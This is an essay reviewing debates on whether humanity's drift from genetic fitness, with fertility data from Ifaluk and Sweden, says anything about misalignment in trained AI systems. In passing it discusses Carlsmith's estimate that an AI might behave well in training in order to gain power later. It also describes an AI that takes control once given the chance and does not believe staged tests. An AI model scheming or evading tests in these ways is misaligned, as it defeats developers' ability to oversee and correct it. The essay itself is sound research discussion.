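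People worry that an AI built to serve human goals will pursue something else, and that humanity will die out as a result. Cannell argues that an equally complete failure in human evolution would have been a species that became so clever that it stopped reproducing and died out. Human brains did become far more capable, but the number of copies of human genes rose enormously.

Nobody can observe the extinction of their own species, so our survival is by itself only weak evidence that intelligence rarely breaks the link between minds and genes. Cannell recognizes this problem and looks for traces of other species. If such failures were common, he argues, we might expect to find ruined cities built by relatives of the elephant, or signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out. He knows of no such finds and concludes that these failures are uncommon.

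The missing ruins are hard to interpret, though. A commenter on Cannell's post points out that they could equally mean that human-level intelligence hardly ever evolves, in which case there were no other species to fail. Only one species on Earth is known to have built a technological culture, so Cannell's evidence comes from a single case, and modern contraception has been widespread for only the last two or three human generations.

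Cannell also answers Soares's point that people do not calculate how their actions affect their genes. He thinks this judges evolution's design by one detail and ignores the fitness it produces. A human brain running on about 20 watts could not work out the genetic consequences of every meal, so a bundle of drives produces more fitness than explicit calculation would. Each drive fails in many individuals, but the others make up for it. Some people also consciously want many descendants, and Cannell gives the examples of nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines and a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. Yudkowsky explained human drives in much the same way in 2007, but he sees a gap between the drives and fitness, while Cannell considers them good engineering.

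*Have we really forsaken natural selection* (Katja Grace, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a broader idea of selection. Grace is responding to the usual complaint that if people cared about spreading their genes, a time as rich as ours would be full of families with fifty children. She argues that selection in the widest sense favours whatever comes into existence and stays there, including genes, memorable ideas and the rocks at the bottom of a mountain. By that standard humans may be doing astonishingly well, because they have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, even though their urges date from 200,000 BC. Grace also thinks there is a large chance that humanity wrecks itself first.

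Several commenters objected. One pointed out that surviving and colonising the galaxy would help with almost any goal, so it is no surprise that humans want to do both. An AI that resembled humans in this respect would also be good at surviving, but that is no reassurance that it would care about people. Another commenter noted that Grace's standard is very easy to meet, since the the universe will eventually run down into a state that persists more or less for ever, and this would also count as success.

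### Old drives and old ways of limiting families

Cannell and Grace look at the whole species, while Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that individual people still want what their ancestors wanted. He also doubts that fitness was ever the target of selection, but his claim about human motives doesn't depend on that.

Sotala objects to the familiar story that evolution gave people a desire for sex, which led to children until contraception recently separated the two. A baby needs years of care and can die from neglect alone, so sex was never enough to leave descendants. People must also have wanted to have children and look after them, and Sotala thinks they mostly still do. In a 2022 survey he cites, 78% of people had children or wanted them.

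He also argues that people limited their families long before modern contraception, citing examples from the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about one-fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family and abandoned any others in the jungle. Ayoreo women in Bolivia often had several brief affairs before settling down, and often buried the babies from these affairs at birth. Anthropologists working there counted 141 births, 54 of which ended in infanticide.

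Forager parents were often short of food or had to carry their children from camp to camp, whereas farmers could put children to work and wanted more of them. Sotala infers that humans evolved a way of weighing children against other things they care about, and that it leads to different choices in different surroundings. He also cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that people in rich societies are returning to the habits of foragers. If so, people who use condoms are limiting births as foragers did, by a more convenient method.

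This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human behaviour reliably served fitness until contraception was invented. But infanticide among foragers may itself have served fitness. A mother who abandons a newborn in a bad year may keep two older children alive, and could end up with more surviving descendants than if she had tried to feed all three. A modern couple who stop at one child despite having plenty of food and space don't face that trade-off.

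The comparison with foragers is also strongest if foragers had clearly smaller families than farmers. Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) re-examined this question after a much-cited survey by Campbell and Wood found no significant difference in average fertility between foragers, small-scale gardeners and farmers. Whether or not they did, traditional families are much larger than modern ones. In one set of 70 populations whose members do not deliberately limit births, women average about 6.1 children, compared with 2.6 in 70 populations whose members do. These figures include babies who died young, so they overstate the gap in surviving children.

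The most useful reply to Sotala came from a commenter who accepted most of his facts but wrote that the claim was that people's old drives persist and now have different consequences, not that people suddenly acquired new drives. Sotala answered by separating two versions of the argument. He agrees with the weak version, which says that a behaviour carries on even when it no longer has the effects that made it useful, so developers can't assume that an AI will keep serving their purpose in new surroundings. He rejects the strong version, which says that the human case gives us reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable compared with what its developers trained. His reason is that most people still want children and many go to a lot of trouble to have them.

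The commenter replied that the argument for inner misalignment had only ever needed the weak version. The weak version is enough to support the claim that selection need not pass on its objective, but Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that the gap will by default grow into a catastrophe, which requires a stronger argument.

### Growing in number while losing ground

Suppose that two lineages in the same population start with 100 people each. One grows by a factor of 1.1 in every generation and the other by a factor of 2. After five generations:

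slow lineage: 100 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 161

fast lineage: 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200

slow lineage's share: 161 / 3,361 ≈ 5%

The slow lineage is 61% larger than when it started, but its share of the population has fallen from 50% to about 5%. If the difference between the lineages is genetic, the slow one's gene variants are being displaced, even though more copies of them exist than before. Smaller differences have the same effect over a longer period. Sotala reproduces a textbook case in which one genotype leaves three offspring per individual and another leaves four. If they start in equal numbers, the more fertile genotype makes up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

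A commenter called TekhneMakre argued against Cannell that natural selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and that it can do so even when a gene's spread makes the whole population worse off. Population size doesn't address the fact that people could do far more to increase their own genes' share of the next generation, and that many know this and choose not to.

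Cannell thought this was a quibble about definitions. He replied that his argument would work for any reasonable measure of evolutionary success, because humans are not a failure by any of them. But the two measures differ. Human genes make up 100% of the human gene pool whether there are eight billion people or eight thousand, so only particular variants can gain or lose a share of it, through the people who carry them. The species can therefore thrive by Cannell's measure while many of its members do badly by TekhneMakre's.

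Cannell also argued that selection acts on groups and species as well as on individuals. TekhneMakre thought that nearly all selection comes from competition between genes within a species, and warned against choosing the measure after seeing the result. If you can pick the most extreme thing a search produced and say the search was for that all along, then no search can ever produce something misaligned.

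### The dialogue between Cannell and TekhneMakre

The argument continued in a published dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre began by separating two processes that people call evolution. "General Evolution" is the tendency of anything that copies itself well, from genes to catchy ideas, to become common. A "Lineage Evolution" is the history of one line of descent, such as the line from the first living thing to us, in which selection repeatedly kept the genes that spread best. Similarly, "humans" can mean individual people or humanity as a whole. TekhneMakre was comparing individual people with their Lineage Evolution, and suspected that Cannell was comparing humanity with General Evolution.

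Cannell thought humanity was the right thing to look at. To state his main argument, let W₀ be the world of about 10,000 years ago and W_T the world today. Let B be what human brains want and E be how well a world scores by genetic fitness.

W_T = opt(W₀, B)

E(W_T) is very large

The first line means that people have spent those 10,000 years changing the world to suit what they want. The second means that the changes have also been extremely good for human genes. Cannell concludes that any difference between B and E has had little effect, because working towards B has produced so much E.

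TekhneMakre replied that the genes may have benefited as a side effect. People develop technology for reasons of their own, technology makes them powerful, and a powerful species can support more members for a while. You can only tell what people want from what they do when they no longer need to do other things to get it. This is a serious gap in Cannell's argument. An employee who cares only about her salary may make her employer a lot of money, but that doesn't show she would keep working there if she won the lottery.

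The choices people make freely are less favourable to Cannell's case. TekhneMakre observed that few men take much interest in donating sperm, and that many couples who could easily raise a child avoid conceiving one. TekhneMakre was also revolted by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre, which is roughly what a pure fitness-maximiser would hope for. Cannell answered that some men go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, and that a few have committed serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre agreed that such people probably count as pursuing fitness, but said there were very few of them.

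They also disagreed about people who have no children. TekhneMakre thought it mattered whether these people would have had children if they had tried, and that many obviously would have. Cannell considered the reason irrelevant, because dying young and deciding against children have the same effect on a person's genes. In many species only a small fraction of individuals ever reproduce, and evolution works by producing many variants and eliminating most of them.

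That is correct as an account of selection, but the dispute is about goals, so it matters why an organism fails to reproduce. If a bear eats a salmon that is swimming upstream to spawn, we learn nothing about whether the salmon was trying to reproduce. We learn much more about a healthy couple's goals if they could afford four children and choose to have none.

Another disagreement was about the future. TekhneMakre expected humans to score very low on genetic fitness once they could do as they liked, because people already say they want other things. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar forecast in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Cannell called this kind of reasoning circular and wanted to judge by what has happened so far.

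He is right that nobody can use the forecast that AI will kill everyone as evidence for itself. But a forecast about birth rates doesn't have to involve AI. We can base it on what people already say they want and how they use contraception, and although that extrapolation may be wrong, it isn't circular.

TekhneMakre stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution's goals, because evolution makes no plans and has no preferences about the long-run future. TekhneMakre's new term was "selection-misalignment", in which a powerful process selects for one thing and produces an agent that plans and acts to achieve another. Humans still fit this description, which doesn't require evolution to want anything.

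Cannell is less optimistic about a single dominant AI than about a population of AIs. He compares the human population with a future population of AIs, and he thinks large numbers are a big part of why evolution succeeded. Individuals vary a lot, but their differences partly cancel out, so a population can serve fitness well even if nearly every member serves it badly. A single AI that suddenly took over would be more like one medieval person who acquired magical powers and remade the world. Cannell put the chance that this world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at 50% to 90%, which he acknowledged leaves a high probability of doom.

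### Salaries and babies on Ifaluk

Cannell and TekhneMakre relied mostly on general knowledge about how people behave, but anthropologists had been collecting data on the subject for decades. Many of them were behavioural ecologists, who expect people generally to act in ways that maximise their reproductive success in the conditions they face. They therefore predict that people who achieve what their culture values, such as wealth or rank, will have more children than those who don't.

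Turke and Betzig (1985), in *Those Who Can Do*, tested this on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll of about half a square mile. They counted 446 inhabitants in 1983 and interviewed them about their families going back at least two generations. When a thirty-year-old man heard that they had come to see how he spent his time, he told them that "most of us spend our time trying to make babies". Most people lived on fish, taro and breadfruit, and a household typically made $10 to $30 a month by selling dried coconut. Thirteen men earned much more, $1 to $3 an hour, in full-time jobs, mostly as elementary school teachers, and four more worked part-time.

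Turke and Betzig estimated that men who had ever earned a salary would father an average of about 8.0 children over their lifetimes, compared with 4.1 for men who had neither a salary nor any special rank. One reason is that salaried men's wives started having children younger. The wives of full-time employees had their first child at 19.5 on average, about three years earlier than other men's wives. All thirteen full-time employees were fathers, whereas 26 of the 66 other men over twenty had no children. Nearly all the men with jobs started work before their first child was born or soon after, so they did not get the jobs because they already had large families.

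Rank made less difference than money. Chiefs, their advisers and their likely successors averaged 5.6 children, but the seven chiefs alone averaged only 3.3, well below the atoll's average of 5.35. Turke and Betzig suspect that venereal disease had left some of them infertile, and one chief had no children in three marriages totalling more than forty years. Without the suspected cases the average rises to 6.0, but removing cases that don't fit is an easy way to rescue a prediction, and seven chiefs are too few to prove much either way.

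Evolutionary psychologists thought that behavioural ecologists were measuring the wrong thing. Donald Symons argued that selection shapes the mind's design, and that counting someone's children reveals little about that design because the number also depends on where they live. Tooby and Cosmides agreed, which is why they called organisms adaptation-executors. They would expect a desire for status to lead to more children in a place like Ifaluk, where wealth still buys food and marriage prospects, but not where conditions have changed, so Turke and Betzig's numbers fit either account.

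The pattern on Ifaluk is common but not universal. According to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, anthropologists have often found that richer people in small-scale societies, particularly men, have more children. Many other studies have found no relationship or the opposite one, especially among people who take part in a market economy. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists assumed people in industrial societies were unlikely to be maximising fitness, and that this was partly why they studied them less for a long time. So the researchers who most expected people to maximise fitness had largely left out the societies that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about.

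### Fewer children and richer descendants

Low fertility in a rich country might still increase fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six, and if the two grow up rich enough to have large families themselves, the small family could leave more descendants. There is some evidence that families in traditional societies faced this choice. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers covering three generations in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland and found signs of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did.

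Modern populations look different. In 1995, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues found that men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, did not have the number of children that would have given them the most grandchildren. Children from smaller families did better economically but did not have more children of their own. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, criticise the Albuquerque sample because it consisted only of opportunistically recruited men. The sample also ended with the men's children, so it would have missed any benefit that took longer to appear.

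Their own study was much better placed to find one. They started with nearly every baby born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, 13,672 people in all, and used national registers to find their descendants up to the end of 2009. By then some members of the cohort had great-great-grandchildren. To compare people whose families were at different stages, they gave each member an estimated fitness:

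F = sum over living descendants of (relatedness × expected number of further children)

The total weights each descendant by relatedness, which is one-half for a child, one-quarter for a grandchild, and so on. A grandchild expected to have two more children would therefore add 0.5.

Goodman and colleagues found that estimated fitness rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. If small families led to more descendants in the long run, estimated fitness should have peaked at a middling number of children. The cohort averaged 1.7 children each, far fewer than would have maximised their fitness. The number of children accounted for 71% of the variation in estimated fitness, but a strong relationship was expected because every child adds descendants. The lack of a peak is therefore more informative than the strength of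 the relationship.

Small families did have social and economic advantages. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university, and they earned more. Most of these advantages were still visible, though smaller, among their grandchildren. Having few children therefore improved descendants' prospects but reduced their number.

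These data come from one cohort in one country with an unusually strong welfare state, and Bolund and colleagues (2017) note that results from different populations conflict on whether the number of children predicts long-term fitness. Still, they are the best evidence on this question for a modern society, and they go against the idea that low fertility is an effective long-term strategy.

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) explain low fertility by something that sounds very much like a proxy in the AI researchers' sense. They argue that people in modern economies have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise their fitness. Kaplan had suggested earlier that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these once reliably led to more surviving children. Education pays well in a modern labour market and almost any child will survive, so parents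 can keep investing in status long after it has stopped producing descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations and classes this one among those in which low fertility is not adaptive.

### Whether large families will inherit the world

Selection may eventually correct low fertility. A commenter under Cannell's post put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, in line with United Nations estimates at the time and slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. The commenter argued that groups below that level will shrink and that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will replace them. Selection could act on many populations in this way, since Goodman and colleagues wrote in 2012 that more than half of the world's people already belonged to populations with fertility below replacement.

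A takeover of this kind could be quick. If a group makes up 1% of a country and has four children per woman, while everyone else has 1.5, the group roughly doubles each generation and the rest shrinks by a quarter. After five generations, or less than 150 years, the group is a majority. But this assumes that all the children stay and have large families too. If half of them leave each generation and adopt their neighbours' habits, the group stops growing.

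Judging by the Swedish data, a taste for large families can be hard to pass on. People in the cohort who came from families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Their estimated fitness was 0.12 standard deviations higher, so there was some effect over the longer run, but too small to transform a population in a few generations. The study compared ordinary Swedish families, not a closed religious community. It had no genetic data, so it can't show whether particular gene variants are becoming more common.

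Another commenter doubted that genes were the main factor, arguing that if selection could easily make people want more children, it would have done so long ago. Today's high-fertility groups probably differ from their neighbours more in culture than in biology, the commenter added, and outsiders can influence a culture. In the commenter's view, birth rates have fallen in every group as countries have grown richer, though later in groups with strong beliefs about family.

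A complete recovery in birth rates would show that selection can close a gap between drives and fitness given enough generations, not that people had been pursuing fitness all along.

### Gene, person or species

Some of these disagreements would disappear if people agreed on what to count and over what period. For the species, the obvious count is the number of people alive, and Cannell is right that humans have been a spectacular success by that measure so far. For a person, the measure is how many descendants they leave compared with how many they could have left, and the Swedish figures support TekhneMakre's view. For a gene, researchers would have to follow variants over several generations to find out whether those that raise fertility under modern conditions are spreading.

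Whether humans continue to succeed by evolution's measure could also depend on what counts as a copy. A commenter on Cannell's post pointed out that everything in evolution so far fits equally well with a process that rewards copies of DNA and one that rewards copies of the same information in any form. Evidence about the past can't show which is right, because both measures have always given the same result. If people one day replaced their DNA with some other molecule, or moved into computers, they would score zero if only DNA counted but might score very high if the information counted in any form.

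The period counted matters most for the species. A count that stops today includes all the growth in human population so far but only the first few decades of very low fertility. If birth rates stay below replacement for another three centuries, a count made then will look much worse. If high-fertility groups come to make up most of the population, it may look better than it does now.

Whether a developer should focus on the species or the individual depends on how evenly they expect power to be spread among AIs. Cannell's choice of the species makes sense if the future contains many AIs of roughly equal power whose faults partly cancel out. Someone who expects one system to become far more powerful than the rest should look at what individual people do once they can do as they please. In Sweden, such people had an average of 1.7 children.

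## The objection that evolution resembles AI training too little

Even if people have clearly abandoned evolution's objective, that is evidence about AI only if evolution and AI training are alike in the ways that matter. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that they are not. He mainly disputes Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment, but he applies the same reasoning to people's lack of interest in their own fitness. The essay won first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and drew several long replies.

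### Evolution as trainer and evolution as designer

The usual comparison treats evolution as the trainer and a person as the finished model. Some critics instead compare evolution to the programmers who choose a network's architecture (how its parts connect) and reward function, and say that training happens in each person's brain during their lifetime. Pope agrees that human training happens within a lifetime, but he also rejects the comparison between evolution and programmers, because what leads programmers to choose a learning method is very different from what led evolution to one.

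| In humans | With evolution as trainer | With evolution as designer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The search for architectures and reward functions |
| The genome | The network's parameters | The code that sets up and runs the training |
| Learning between birth and death | What the finished model does when it runs | Training |
| Teaching, books and other culture | New inputs to the finished model | Training data |
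| An adult's values | The model's goals | The model's goals |
| Modern people using contraception | A trained model in unfamiliar surroundings | A new model with different training data |

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on how the brain learns, gives a version of the right-hand column in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He compares the human genome to the folder of code for training a program to play Pac-Man. Growing up corresponds to training the program, and evolution at most to an automated search over a few settings. A comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* extends the comparison to culture. Genes may fix the brain's initial structure and reward functions, but the ideas a person absorbs are the dataset, which the commenter thinks does more to determine the resulting mind.

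If evolution is treated as the trainer, contraception is a standard case of pseudo-alignment. If evolution is instead treated as the designer, the learning may have worked perfectly and the fault lies in the choice of reward, which makes contraception closer to a failure of outer alignment.

Comparing evolution to an AI's designers rather than to its training does not remove the worry, though. One commenter who prefers this comparison says that people don't value exactly what would maximise their rewards, and don't value what would maximise their fitness. The commenter expects both gaps in AI, so a system's goals could differ from what scored well in training and from what its developers intended. Someone else replied that developers should be able to keep the second gap much smaller than it is in humans, because they can build far more of what they want into the reward than evolution could.

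Computer scientists have built systems with both levels, selection and learning. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, a paper on how learning and evolution interact, points out that a programmer who breeds learning programs can give both levels the same goal, so a two-level process need not produce a mismatch. But the paper predicts that the two levels' goals will diverge as problems get harder. In its example, each program learns to classify things accurately, while selection favours programs that classify cheaply.

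### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope begins with an ordinary animal species, in which each generation learns through many billions of small adjustments to its members' brains. What the animals learn is lost when they die, and the only thing passed on is a slight change in which genes are common. Selection can therefore favour better learners, but it cannot correct an animal that learns the wrong thing.

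Humans found a way round this by passing on part of what they learn through culture. To estimate how much difference it made, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Natural selection makes one update in that time. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture, then:

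1.26 billion / 10,000 ≈ 126,000

Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The inputs to his estimate are guesses, and nobody knows how to compare an update in a brain with a change in a gene pool, though he thinks the brain's updates probably count for more. Even if his estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times faster.

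On this account, the human leap in abilities did not require a sudden improvement in brains. Billions of times more optimization had gone into individual learning than into the genome, but the results were lost with each generation. Once people could pass on even a little of what they had learned, progress became very fast.

Pope argues that AI developers don't leave a comparable reserve unused, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of tiny models and deleting each one. When OpenAI built GPT-4, it did much of the tuning on small models and predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all this tuning used as much computing power as the final run. He grants that training each new model from scratch also discards what earlier models learned, but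 argues that each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old computation would speed up AI progress far less than culture sped up human progress.

While that part of the argument is about abilities, Pope's argument about goals starts from the claim that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. A modern person's brain has been learning from modern rewards since birth. It was not trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern world, as people often describe it. So the human case shows that the same kind of learner turns out differently on different data, which is unsurprising. One commenter gives the example of ice cream, which people like because they ate some and found it rewarding.

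This is a good reason not to treat contraception as a simple case of distribution shift, but it applies less well to innate traits. Babies like sweetness and dislike pain because of genes that were selected in past environments, so although each brain learns afresh, it learns under an old reward system. A developer who reuses a reward function in a new setting could have the same problem.

AI models are often "trained in one environment, deployed in another" in the literal sense that Pope says humans are not. Developers finish training a model, fix its parameters and then release it into situations that did not occur in its training. Pope's argument therefore removes humans as an example of this danger but does not make the danger any smaller for AI.

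### Grandchildren and the genome

Pope has also argued that evolution had no means of making people care about fitness. The human genome's roughly three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes of information, too little to specify each of the hundred trillion or so connections in an adult brain. Genes instead set up a learning process and some reward circuitry, and a person's concepts, including any concept of fitness, form later from experience.

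The size of the genome is probably the lesser problem, since a gene that could target a desire would not need many letters to strengthen it. The greater problem is that a gene would have to target, before birth, whichever pattern of brain connections will later represent "genetic fitness". Our ancestors had no such concept, as Yudkowsky had already noted, so selection had nothing to strengthen. Pope compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only alter the shape of its fuselage before take-off and don't know where the airport is.

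He thinks this fully explains why people don't care about fitness, and that it would have happened even in a world where inner alignment was never a problem for AI. Gradient descent adjusts the network that holds the concepts, and AI systems will presumably have a concept of human values while training is still going on. Another participant in the discussion drew the difference as a chain:

blueprint → agent → behaviour

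Evolution changes the blueprint, whereas AI training changes the agent directly.

A critic replied that gradient descent is less direct than this suggests. Like evolution, it makes whatever small changes improve the score, regardless of how those changes work. It doesn't find and edit a separate store of values inside the network. The critic therefore expects training to build up a mess that later training doesn't clean up. As possible evidence, they point out that it is hard to retrain a finished language model to fill gaps in the middle of a text, though apparently easy to teach this from the start.

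The critic also doubted that our ancestors had no relevant concept, since they surely understood "many descendants" or "the power of my family". In a separate discussion, a commenter developed this into what seems the best reply to the genome argument. Our ancestors could understand "many grandchildren", which is a far better guide to fitness than hunger or lust, yet people didn't evolve to aim for it. The commenter feels slightly happier imagining a couple of grandchildren than none, but a hundred sounds worse, partly because they like calm. They claim that if all these motives were replaced by a simple desire for more grandchildren, they would have higher fitness today, and probably would have had it in the ancestral environment too.

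If so, a missing concept can't be the whole explanation. The commenter suggests four other obstacles:

- Working out how each friendship affects the expected number of grandchildren takes time that an ancestor could have spent better.
- Our ancestors may not have been clever enough for such long-range plans.
- Evolution has to adapt machinery that already exists.
- The route from genes to motives is so indirect that some changes may be nearly impossible to find.

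AI systems also have limited time to plan, and their training may reuse whatever worked earlier. The indirect route is much less of a problem for AI, because fewer steps separate a network's parameters from its concepts. The commenter therefore expects AIs to end up with unreliable proxies for the intended goal, though perhaps somewhat better ones than ours.

The defender of the genome argument answered that understanding a goal is not enough for selection to instil it. Some people would also have had to use the goal in making plans, carry out those plans and leave more descendants as a result, and genes would have had to be able to strengthen the tendency. The defender then conceded that, on this reading, the missing-concept theory is consistent with the evidence but does not necessarily explain it better than its rivals, a much weaker claim than Pope's that it explains everything.

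### Landmines for hubcaps

Pope thinks we should stop using evolution in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he imagines engineers who are building ever more powerful cars and hear a warning that such cars tend to explode. The only evidence is that cars from an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers find that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and fit its cars with live landmines instead of hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing from this. Their fuel tanks may catch fire, but studying the wreckage of EVO-Inc.'s cars won't help them prevent that, and might even lead them to put armour between the driver and the wheels.

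Pope says an AI developer who wanted to repeat evolution's result for the same reasons would have to build, inside the training process, a learner whose own objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this as foolish as the hubcaps, and a waste of computing power. Researchers have tried two-level training, in one case with an inner loop that used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

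The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, describes this as an argument about a reference class, the set of past cases we use to predict a new one. Pope claims that the human case supports nobody's side, including his own. Mowshowitz thought even the absurd example fails to show this. If a company with landmines for hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, we would learn something about how far to trust companies with dangerous products. He argued that two cases always differ in some of their causes, which weakens a comparison but rarely makes it useless, and that by Pope's standard we would have to give up most arguments from past cases.

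Pope replied with probabilities. Let G be the claim that general features of learning systems cause sharp left turns, and E the fact that humans went through one. By Bayes' rule:

odds of G after seeing E = odds of G before × P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

Soares's argument requires P(E | not G) to be close to 0, which makes E strong evidence for G. Pope thinks it is close to 1, because the sudden arrival of culture would have produced the jump even if G were false. The fraction is then about 1, so E should not change our opinion of G. Pope added that most facts are not evidence about most other facts. For example, the dust specks on his pillow are not evidence about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

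Mowshowitz pointed out that evolution and AI training have more in common than dust and warheads do, and Pope accepts that they share some causes. In both, for example, a stronger optimiser that runs for longer makes more progress. But Pope thinks a shared cause can have quite different effects in different structures. He would expect this one to produce an explosion when combined with the sudden arrival of culture, but only to continue the existing trend in AI development.

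In his original response, Mowshowitz had also imagined a history in which civilisation took millions of years to develop, with steady gains, and people consciously worked to maximise their fitness all along. He argued that it would be strange if such a history didn't make us more optimistic about AI, so the real one should make us at least a little less optimistic. Pope answered that such a world is close to impossible and would contradict nearly all his models of how learning systems gain abilities.

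They disagree about the value of P(E | not G), which is close to 1 only if Pope's explanation of the human jump is correct. Someone who gives that explanation a 50% chance of being right, and thinks that otherwise only general factors could have caused the jump, should put P(E | not G) at about 0.5. The human case would then be weak evidence for G, doubling its odds.

Someone can distrust the comparison and still be quite worried. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether an AI might behave well in training only in order to gain power later. He notes several differences that confound a comparison with evolution. Evolution selects genomes that then build brains, humans accumulate culture, and our ancestors had no trainer to escape, whereas an AI might hope to get beyond the reach of the developers who can retrain it. Even so, he puts the chance of such scheming at about 25% for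 a goal-directed system of roughly human ability or somewhat above, trained by standard methods and aware of its situation. His main reason, which doesn't depend on how humans evolved, is that a great many goals would give an AI a motive to perform well in training.

### Whether other animals lose what they learn

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, calls Pope's account of evolutionary history somewhere between speculative and wrong, because animals had many ways of passing things on besides genes. Parents teach, offspring imitate, mothers influence their young through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two brain regions respond both when the animal performs a hand action and when it sees another animal perform it, which looks like a mechanism for learning by copying. If such channels were already available and passing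 on more knowledge was so valuable, Kulveit finds it suspicious that no animal exploited them long before humans did.

He suggests instead that animals may have passed on about as much as was worth passing on, until something else changed and made further learning more valuable. Ideas that spread from brain to brain may have started a second evolutionary process, faster than the genetic one, that led to fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists. To show that the capacity to copy others is different from the content copied, he imagines a world in which repeating exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Creatures there could have plenty of capacity to copy one another and still lack the spell, and the change would be abrupt once one of them found it.

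Modern children absorb far more than young chimps, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. Genes have been adapting to culture for something like ten thousand generations, so our unusual capacity to learn may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Kulveit compares this to chihuahuas, which differ greatly from wolves, although nobody thinks an unused capacity for loyalty in their ancestors led to the change.

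A commenter who hadn't read Pope's essay thought this was partly a quibble. Beaver dams don't pass on much information and don't last many generations. Imitation can show a young animal how to do something but not why it works, and understanding why lets the next generation improve on it. Pope's argument would still hold if he had said that other animals cannot steadily build on what earlier generations learned, instead of saying that they lose it all.

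The amended claim seems to support much of Pope's account of the speed of human progress, but it doesn't justify his confidence, because he rules out evolution as evidence only if we understand what caused the human jump. Kulveit agrees with Pope that people draw overly strong lessons from human evolution, and thinks that our ignorance about culture leaves us ignorant about AI too.

### What developers can do that evolution could not

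William MacAskill accepts evolution as a way of giving beginners the gist of AI training, or of showing that you don't automatically get what you trained for in new situations. He thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment will be. The most basic difference he sees is that evolution was not trying to produce beings that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He also lists four things that developers can do and evolution could not:

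- They can observe an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones they have designed to bring out its faults.
- They can shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, instead of choosing among minds built from randomly varied genomes.
- They can look inside the system with interpretability tools, though so far these give only a partial view.
- They can train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded very strongly.

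The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen thinks this misses the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. On his reading, the book uses evolution and several AI examples to show that the link between a training environment and the preferences it produces is complicated and poorly understood, even within a single training run. That premise alone shows only that alignment requires competent people. The book reaches its stronger conclusion by adding that some of the unexpected effects are hard to spot or repair, and that some appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, revised its own thinking or built other AIs. Gillen argues that MacAskill's list might help developers find and repair faults, but doesn't make the result of one run more predictable.

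A critic asked which of MacAskill's advantages couldn't be part of a single training run. Gillen replied that he was using "a single training run" to mean gradient descent on a training set, with nobody examining the intermediate results and making adjustments. The critic thought very few readers would interpret the book that way, and added that if its argument is that narrow, the book should explain how it applies to real AI development, where people do both.

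Gillen's reading makes the argument from evolution easier to defend but less important to the case for catastrophe. If humans show only that one unsupervised run is unpredictable, most of that case has to rest on the claims about finding and repairing faults, and evolution involved no attempt at either.

Another participant in the discussion argued that testing might fail where it matters most, when an AI goes from having few options to having enormous ones, including taking control. Giving a general one battalion at a time could test his loyalty, but it wouldn't show what he would do with the whole army. Testers could stage a fake opportunity to take control, but the AI might not believe it, just as a person wouldn't believe he had been made emperor of the galaxy.

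### The designer who went away

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions. He still thinks humans offer a warning, but he replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Ev tries to design humans with high inclusive fitness 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design on groups of people in Africa, makes some corrections, and leaves, returning in 2025 to see how things have gone.

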